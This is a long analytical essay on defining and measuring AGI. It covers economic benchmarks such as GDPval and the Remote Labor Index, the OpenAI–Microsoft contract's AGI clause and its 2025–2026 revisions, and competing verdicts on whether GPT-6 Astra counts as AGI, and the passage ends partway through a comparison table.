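The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and ranks unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour. In the original study, each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's name sometimes appeared in its responses. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, so a difference of a few points between models may not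 mean much.

In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. That December, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI said the newer model worked more than 11 times as fast as the experts, at less than 1% of the cost.

OpenAI has since built an internal second version with longer tasks from real projects in fields like consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. This gain does not show how either model compares with a professional, and scores on the two versions are not interchangeable.

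The 70.9% score does not show that the model "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". It includes ties, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100% without outperforming anybody. It also gives every occupation the same number of tasks, regardless of how many people do it or what they earn. Scored this way, each of the three kinds of work in the invented economy would count for a third of the total. The clerical system would get 33%, which matches neither clerical work's share of hours nor its share of wages.

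Coverage is a bigger problem. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, out of more than $10 trillion in total US wages. Even if success on 30 tasks proved mastery of a whole occupation, a perfect score would cover less than a third of paid work by value.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about autonomy. Each request supplies everything the model needs to know, whereas office workers often have to make some effort to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context, models performed worse. They also excluded work that depends on unwritten know-how, proprietary software or talking to people.

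In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reject GDPval's aim of representing the economy. They call it a mistake to choose work by its share of GDP, because AI's effects are so unevenly spread. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. That selection is sensible for someone deciding whether an expensive model is worth paying for, but it can't show whether a system outperforms people at *most* work, since most work may be in the areas it leaves out.

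### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks and Khoja, who also worked on the percentage score for AGI, helped write it. It tests AI on whole projects that freelancers have already done for pay. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, bought samples of their past work and added some projects from elsewhere. After several rounds of review, they had 240 projects in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few large projects raise those averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

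The AI gets the client's brief and input files and must deliver finished work. Three evaluators compare this work with the freelancer's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The AI's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

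In October 2025, an agent called Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%. Evaluators found that 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Still, assessing an eight-second video doesn't require fine judgment, and the low scores are hard to attribute to overly strict evaluators.

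Mazeika and colleagues also report results in dollars, which again raises the question of whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or their dollar value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an automation rate of 2.1%, but the projects Sonnet completed were worth about 50% more.

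A further measure, "autoflation", asks how much cheaper the whole bundle of projects becomes if the client always chooses the cheapest option that works:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{human cost},\ \text{lowest successful AI cost})}{\sum \text{human cost}}$$

Suppose freelancers charged $100, $200 and $700 for three projects. An AI completes the first for $5 and the second for $250, and fails at the third. Its automation rate is 67%, and it has done 30% of the work by value. But the client would still hire a person for the second project, so the three projects cost $905 instead of $1,000, and autoflation is 9.5%.

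In 2025, GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval but 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The index's freelance projects take longer, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer. The kind of work probably matters more. The index contains a lot of 3D modeling, video and audio, where a model has to look at or listen to its own work to find mistakes, while most GDPval products are documents of some kind.

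The same report gave new scores:

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous best) | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The increase reflects changes in the testing setup as well as better models. The testers gave the three newest models a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent also criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. How much of the gain came from this setup is unknown. The scores also predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Both may well do better, particularly since operating software was one of the older models' main weaknesses.

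One project asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model was a crude, malformed block. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to find this out. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but scored the new ones much too high. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. For some time, any claim that AI has passed the charter's threshold would have to rest on expensive human judgment.

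The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it for the research group Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, along with GDPval and a third benchmark. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end.

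Epoch AI has also tested AI more directly, on work done by Epoch's own employees. *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed that people pick tasks they regularly do, let AI agents attempt them and repeat the exercise as the agents improve. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead its index of general AI capability. Epoch is one small research organization, and its staff were in effect judging whether AI could replace them. But the tasks did not have to be adapted for a benchmark, and the result is recent, so it is better evidence than the older scores that the best models still fall short on some ordinary professional work.

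### Doing a task, replacing a worker and raising output

A system that could do every GDPval task perfectly might still be unable to replace a single worker. To be included in GDPval, an occupation needed only 60% of its tasks to be digital, so up to 40% of the work in a qualifying job can be outside what the benchmark can test. An employer who wanted to replace the worker would need another person or system to do the rest.

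Conversely, a system can be useful long before it is reliable. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who asks a model for a draft, checks it, and does the task alone if the draft isn't good enough. Suppose the task takes $h$ hours by hand, checking takes $r$ hours, and the draft is acceptable with probability $p$. With one try, the expected time is

$$r + (1 - p)\,h$$

In GDPval, a task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and checking a model's draft takes about one. At an acceptance rate of 47.6%, the best score of October 2025, the professional would need an average of 4.7 hours per task, a saving of a third. Using the model saves time whenever the acceptance rate $p$ is greater than $r/h$, the ratio of checking time to task time, which here is one in seven. A model that fails most of the time can therefore still raise a professional's output considerably, but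 every task still needs the professional, at least to identify bad drafts.

More output on one task doesn't mean as much more output from the whole business. Writing code, for instance, is only part of producing a software release. People also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what goes wrong. If coding is a share $f$ of the work and becomes $s$ times as fast while everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

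$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Suppose coding is 40% of the work in software development and AI makes it three times as fast. Output rises by 36%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise it by only 67%, since the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. Such a system may far outperform people at coding, but under the charter's definition that covers only 40% of software development.

Figures for jobs and adoption are harder still to connect with the definition. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. A company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut jobs in the hope that AI will replace the workers, so the count doesn't establish that AI can do their work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index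 Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure includes uses that replace no worker, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe.

### Whether a law or a price can make a system less intelligent

Critics of economic definitions object that automation depends on factors unrelated to intelligence. Suppose two countries have the same medical AI, which diagnoses patients better than doctors do, but only one allows its use. If AGI means AI that has taken over most work, the same software might be AGI in one country but not the other. A strike, a cautious insurer or a shortage of chips could also limit automation.

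The objection applies to any definition that counts the work machines have actually taken over, but mostly not to the charter's, which depends on whether systems *outperform* people. The medical AI outperforms doctors in both countries. Nilsson likewise wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would mean most paid tasks *could* be automated, and Morris and colleagues made it one of their principles that potential is enough. OpenAI built GDPval because adoption and GDP growth reflect a new ability only after a delay. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

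Cost is harder to set aside. A system that does a freelancer's $200 project for $250 can do the work, but an employer would hardly say that it outperforms the freelancer. The Remote Labor Index limited spending on Fable 5 to $150 per project, close to the median price of the human work. Costs also vary widely between systems of similar ability. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. If "outperform" includes value for money, a price cut can turn a system into AGI without changing what it can do. If it refers only to quality, a system could qualify even if it were far too expensive to use in place of human workers, and few people would expect that system to change the economy.

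Whether work is "economically valuable" also depends on what people want. Some people pay for a live concert, a priest or a human judge precisely because a person is doing the work, and no increase in intelligence would let a machine outperform humans at that. If enough demand moved to work of this kind, the share of work, by value, at which AI outperforms humans could fall below half without AI getting worse at anything. The charter's definition is therefore partly about the economy, even on its most favorable reading.

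Separating ability from adoption also makes ability harder to test. A test that leaves out law, trust and office politics must also leave out the work that involves them, and both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude work that requires talking to other people. Employers will mostly learn whether a system can calm an angry client or notice that a colleague's figures are wrong by letting it try. The medical AI may have the same abilities in a country that forbids it to see patients as in one that allows it, but there will be much less evidence of them in the country with the ban.

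## OpenAI and Microsoft: a definition written into a contract

For nearly seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The arrangement began in July 2019, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It chose instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, according to an announcement quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

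The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) gives the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system", so the contract seems to require a single system that outperforms humans at most of this work. The change may have been accidental, but on a plain reading it raises the threshold.

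OpenAI's public announcement that month described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human. A system might outperform ordinary workers at most jobs without being a world expert in anything, so it could meet one description but not the other.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

For its $1 billion, Microsoft received a claim on up to $20 billion of OpenAI's profits, the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and an exclusive one-year license to commercialize one of its models. These terms appear in a federal court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Musk case. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, each time gaining broader rights to OpenAI's intellectual property.

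But Microsoft's licenses would not cover AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide when OpenAI had attained it, VentureBeat reported. The clause was originally meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company, according to The Decoder, which summarized reporting by The Information in June 2025. Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", Futurism reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Microsoft accepted it because the company was so far behind in AI in 2019.

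The clause gave the two companies opposite interests in the definition. A low threshold would let OpenAI's board declare AGI early and keep its best models from Microsoft, while a higher one would extend Microsoft's access. Microsoft also had no obvious alternative, because the contract reportedly barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030.

By 2025 Altman was suggesting that AGI was near, while Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed such talk as "AGI hype" and said the real test would be whether global GDP grew by 10% a year. Both may have been sincere, but the contract gave each man a financial reason to hold his view.

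OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. This would have been a weak case under the contract's definition, since programming is a small part of economically valuable work, but OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether the definition was met. Microsoft could have sued, alleging bad faith, but the models in dispute might well have been obsolete by the time a court ruled. Windows Central noted that the case might have taken a very long time.

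OpenAI could not use the clause freely either. GeekWire found in court filings that Microsoft had contributed 85% of the limited partners' money, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025 OpenAI needed to restructure, partly because a financing round led by SoftBank depended on it. Microsoft withheld its approval while it tried to get the clause removed. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI in the contract with superintelligence, a threshold that was also vague but further away.

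### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies added a test that sounds easier to apply. According to The Information, in a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate "the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion.

The number reflects limits OpenAI had set on how much profit each investor could take, not a measure of intelligence. The court order lists Microsoft's limits as $20 billion for its 2019 investment, $12 billion for 2021 and $60 billion for 2023. They add up to $92 billion, which also appears in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. GeekWire reported that Nadella confirmed the figure on the witness stand in May 2026. The number makes some sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would have less to complain about if it lost access once a system could pay it everything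 OpenAI had promised.

Under this definition, the threshold for AGI would rise, oddly, without any change in the machines or in anyone's idea of what AGI is. The $60 billion limit was set to increase by 20% a year from January 2025, which would add $12 billion that month and take Microsoft's total to $104 billion.

A program that can only design drugs would pass the profit test if it earned $10 billion a year for ten years, although it would fall far short of the charter's definition. If OpenAI built a system that outperforms people at nearly all work and gave it away for anyone to run, the system would meet the charter's definition but might fail the profit test, because few people would pay OpenAI for it.

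OpenAI could reply that the test is about what a system is *able* to earn, and that it could have sold this one. This is a fair answer for a single company with a unique product. It works less well if three companies release equally good systems in the same month, because competition would push prices down toward costs. Perhaps none of the three systems could then earn $100 billion, even though each could do most of the world's work.

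Whether the drug program would have triggered the clause depends on how the profit test related to the older definition, and reports differ on this. In June 2025, The Decoder described the test as a separate provision called "Sufficient AGI", which would end Microsoft's exclusive rights. A narrow but very profitable product might then have been enough. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* instead describes the profits as an additional requirement for a system that already outperforms humans at most commercially valuable work. Under that requirement, the drug program would not qualify, and the profit test would only make AGI harder to reach. The name "Sufficient AGI" fits the first version better.

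Under either version, OpenAI's board only had to determine that the technology could earn the money, not that it already had. When The Information reported the test, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so any determination would have been a long-range forecast. For example, a system that made a $5 billion profit in its first year would earn about $80 billion over ten years and fail the test if profits grew by 10% a year, but would earn about $130 billion and pass if they grew by 20%.

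Microsoft had to approve the board's method, which gave it some control that it had lacked under the 2019 definition. It could have objected to the growth rate, the number of years or the assumed cost of computing. The companies had agreed on a number, but they could still have argued for years about whether a system would reach it.

### A panel to check the declaration

Microsoft approved the restructuring in October 2025, and the two companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) set out its terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. (GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself, which would have given it more power than the companies' wording does.)

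The panel was thus a safeguard against declaring AGI too early. It could do nothing about a late declaration, but OpenAI had little reason to delay, because Microsoft would lose several things once AGI was official:

- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models
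- its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030
- its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, although payments already owed could be spread over a longer period

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft also kept its rights to model weights and architecture, which the agreement did not count as research methods. It could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, subject to limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration. A declaration would still have cost Microsoft money, but it would no longer have ended the company's access to OpenAI's best models.

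The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, and *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* pointed out that this left the panel's criteria unclear. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. So the panel would presumably have had a definition to apply, but the statement didn't specify it.

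The restructuring removed the limits on Microsoft's returns, so there was no longer a maximum profit that a system would have to be capable of generating. If the definition was still the profit test, the companies must have kept the old figure or agreed on a new one.

If the panel had only the 2019 sentence to apply, its members could have agreed on every fact and still split. For example, the clerical system in the invented economy above qualifies by hours but not by wages. On a panel of three, if one member counted hours and another counted wages, the third member's choice of measure would decide the vote. Both companies could have foreseen this, so their main dispute would have been over who chose the third member.

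A panel could still have settled the legal dispute if both companies had agreed to accept its verdict, which would have determined who owed what, as an arbitrator's decision does. Contracts often contain vague standards such as "reasonable efforts", and courts enforce them, but judges can consult many earlier cases about what is reasonable, and nobody had ever ruled on AGI. The panel's verdict would have given people outside the two companies little reason to believe that AGI had arrived.

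For two independent panels to be likely to reach the same verdict, the contract would have needed a dated list of kinds of work with a weight for each, a human to compare the system against, rules on which tools that person may use, a limit on the system's cost, and a test with a pass mark. The 2019 contract specified who would decide and what would follow, but almost none of these details. The 2023 addition set a pass mark in dollars and left the test to later negotiation.

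There is a good argument for leaving part of the definition open. A test written in 2019 could easily have missed abilities that turned out to matter, and OpenAI could have trained a system specifically to pass it. Experts with some discretion can notice when a system does well on the test but badly at the work. The companies could have specified in the contract the kinds of work and the kind of human the system would be compared with, then let a panel of experts choose new tasks when the time came. They would still have needed a rule for appointing the panel, since no set of criteria removes judgment entirely.

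### Dates instead of a threshold

On April 27, 2026, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms in the same words, and the announcement does not mention AGI.

| Right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | Interface for developers only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, normally Azure first |
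| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called the phrase only an apparent reference to the clause. The conclusion that the clause is gone is well supported, because the new terms either end the rights that depended on AGI or give them a fixed date, and Brockman has since said that AGI no longer triggers a contract. The exception is access to research methods, which the announcement does not mention.

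A dispute about cloud computing led the companies to renegotiate. The Information reported that OpenAI wanted to offer products on Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft was concerned this could violate their contract. Under the new terms, OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI could not end, reportedly up to $38 billion, and no longer had to give OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. Siegler sees the end of the AGI clause as OpenAI's concession, since the clause had given it power over Microsoft.

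A fixed end date of 2032 requires no panel to verify, but it doesn't serve the original clause's purpose of keeping a single company from controlling the technology. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that clearly meets the charter's definition, Microsoft will have a license to use it for at least three more years. The main protection against such control is now that OpenAI may also license the technology to Microsoft's competitors.

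## GPT-6 Astra: one model judged by several definitions

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, a declaration of AGI no longer affected what the company owed Microsoft. Greg Brockman could welcome reporters to the "AGI era" without a board vote or a panel of experts. Others had announced AGI before him, mostly by a lower standard than the definitions from DeepMind, Hendrycks or OpenAI's charter.

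### Claims of arrival before Astra

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, Musser reports. People who lose their language after brain damage can often still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas says that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models, so mastering language is enough to make them AGI. If he is right, both Astra and the far weaker models of 2023 qualify as AGI.

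Microsoft researchers made a more cautious claim in March 2023, when they described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Critics accused them of commercial hype, and even Altman called the model flawed and limited, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in Nature that AI had already reached human-level intelligence by reasonable standards, including Alan Turing's. In Turing's imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by reading a text conversation. Short versions of the game are a weak standard. Kahn points out that the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed the test in a live competition in 2014 although it had few other human abilities.

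In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion within five to 20 years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, adding that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable forever. He imagined an app that many people use for a couple of months before it dies away, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

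Huang's reading of the test in Fridman's question makes it very easy to pass, because only one agent has to succeed once. If 100,000 agents each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a billion-dollar hit, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Yet any particular agent will almost certainly fail, and nobody would call a person with those odds a capable founder.

By April, more and more people on social media were calling the latest models AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd checked this claim against four prominent definitions and concluded that the models met none of them. The definitions were the Competent level of DeepMind's grid, the Hendrycks definition, the one in OpenAI's charter, and that of AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which requires AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

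Todd's reasons were that the models of that spring were worse than almost anyone at managing projects that took more than a couple of days, dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and learning from experience for longer than about a week. They also often failed at simple web navigation. Astra clearly improved at web navigation, but the benchmarks OpenAI emphasized in September provide less evidence about the other weaknesses.

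### What Brockman and Huang said in September

At the press briefing for Astra, Brockman made claims of different strengths. He said that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He thought it "reasonable" to call Astra the first model of the AGI era (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). He was firmer about his own view, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). But he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

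When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He was therefore giving an opinion, with no formal process behind it.

He was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said AI would cross most people's threshold for AGI somewhere around Astra: "Maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model." OpenAI had originally expected a single moment that everyone would recognize.

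Brockman gave no test, but he did name abilities that impressed him, including computer use. Since 2015 he had imagined an AI that could see a screen and operate a keyboard and mouse, because such a system could in principle do anything people do with software. Earlier models usually needed a custom connector for each program, and many programs had none. Astra can operate programs directly, but it failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0.

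The other ability was learning. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require continuous learning, Brockman replied that what matters is that a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, whether by changing its weights or by writing notes in a scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues would count many such notes as a substitute for memory, so Brockman's standard is easier to meet than theirs. He didn't say how much a system would have to learn, or over what period.

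Three days after the launch, Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived," that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that 400,000 more were on the way. The post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, contains no definition of AGI or test for it. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang did not mention the billion-dollar company either. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told her that Astra might be able to build such a company in theory, but that this would remain hypothetical until someone saw it happen.

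On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) concludes that Nvidia and OpenAI interpreted the same model differently. That doesn't follow, because someone who agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived could have more reason to be cautious.

### The AGI Society looks for a test

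A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an organization with its own AGI conference and journal, assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists.

The proposals include Turing's game, Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Researchers had not directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

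On ordinary benchmarks, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. With the help of tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. These scores fit a jagged profile, but they don't show how people would do on the same tasks, so they can't show whether Astra is above or below human level. Humanity's Last Exam has questions from dozens of specialist fields, and 57.2% may be far more than any one person could score.

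The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. While the discovery is evidence of what OpenAI can build, it doesn't show that Astra could have made it.

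OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", so a defender of the AGI claim could count the two models together. But Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra. OpenAI could have AGI under the charter even if Astra by itself is not AGI.

### Ten tasks from a bet

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. According to Forrester, he called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He referred to ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

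- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies without making things up
- master the basics of a new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description
- write a Pulitzer-caliber book
- write an Oscar-caliber screenplay
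- make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check

Marcus and Brundage would regard success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Three of the tasks (the book, the screenplay and the discovery) are beyond almost everyone, so a system has to do at least one of them to reach eight.

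Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of what a well-educated adult can do, the standard in the definition that Marcus co-wrote with Hendrycks. But very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. The list is closer to Hassabis's definition. Forrester's complaint about superintelligence is fair if AGI means what an ordinary educated person can do.

The public evidence covers parts of two tasks. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, but these are small puzzle games without stories or fast action. It formalized the Navier–Stokes proof, but Marcus and Brundage want a system that can formalize arbitrary proofs. Nobody has run all ten tasks, so it is not known whether Astra would pass.

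In a post that the forum user gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He felt vindicated, because he had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra had built some while working.

### Objections from researchers, and one yes

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. That prediction is easy to test, and DeepMind's directors conceded that same month that current systems still fail at some basic tasks. Walsh also thinks that no single test for AGI will ever exist, because of the word "general".

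Legg considered it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI, even though he could have used his own lower threshold, minimal AGI.

Goertzel, who had used Astra, told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is an odd reason to deny that Astra has human-level intelligence, because it describes a system that performs at human level or above, though presumably only on the tasks he had given it. A system that could do everything Goertzel can would meet most definitions of AGI. The lack of a creative spark is a better objection, but only if AGI requires more creativity than most people show.

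Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how models acquire their abilities. He argues that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet or use vast computing power for simple questions. It would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less. Bach's standard is stricter than Chollet's, which requires human efficiency. Astra's low action counts don't show that it meets Bach's standard, because they leave out its training and computing power.

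Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement was stable enough to judge it by. That reasoning counts equally against confidently claiming that Astra is not AGI. It is a stronger objection to Brockman and Huang, who claimed that AGI had arrived and so needed to define the term.

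The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached the level of a well-educated adult. He had asked a model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours. An assistant who needed that much supervision would not be very useful. However, the model was GPT-5.6, not Astra, and operating software was one of the abilities that had improved most.

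Halperin also suggests treating real interest rates, the return on government bonds after inflation, as a sign of AGI. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about a point to real rates. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but they hardly moved in response to Astra. This shows that bond investors did not suddenly expect explosive growth, but Astra may still have human-level abilities, which a system can have without changing the economy much.

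Forrester, a research and consulting company, was unusual in calling GPT-6 Astra AGI and citing criteria it had already published. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, beginning with "competent AGI". Forrester judged that Astra met the tool-building criterion because it had written its own code libraries to solve unfamiliar games. Astra had also learned within a session, but it did not retain what it learned. Forrester considered collaboration the weakest of the three abilities, because Astra does not build up shared context with people over months as a colleague does.

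Forrester published its criteria in advance, so it can't fairly be accused of fitting a definition to the model. But its first stage only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision". Many narrow programs fit that part of the description, which is hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition of AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains. Forrester's "competent AGI" is also much easier to reach than the Competent level in DeepMind's grid.

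### Astra under each definition

In this table, "not shown" means that the public evidence is insufficient for a yes, not that Astra took the test and failed.

| Definition or test | Evidence about Astra | Verdict | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: open-ended abilities through language | Can attempt almost any request in words | Yes, as for the models of 2023 | Nothing the definition depends on |
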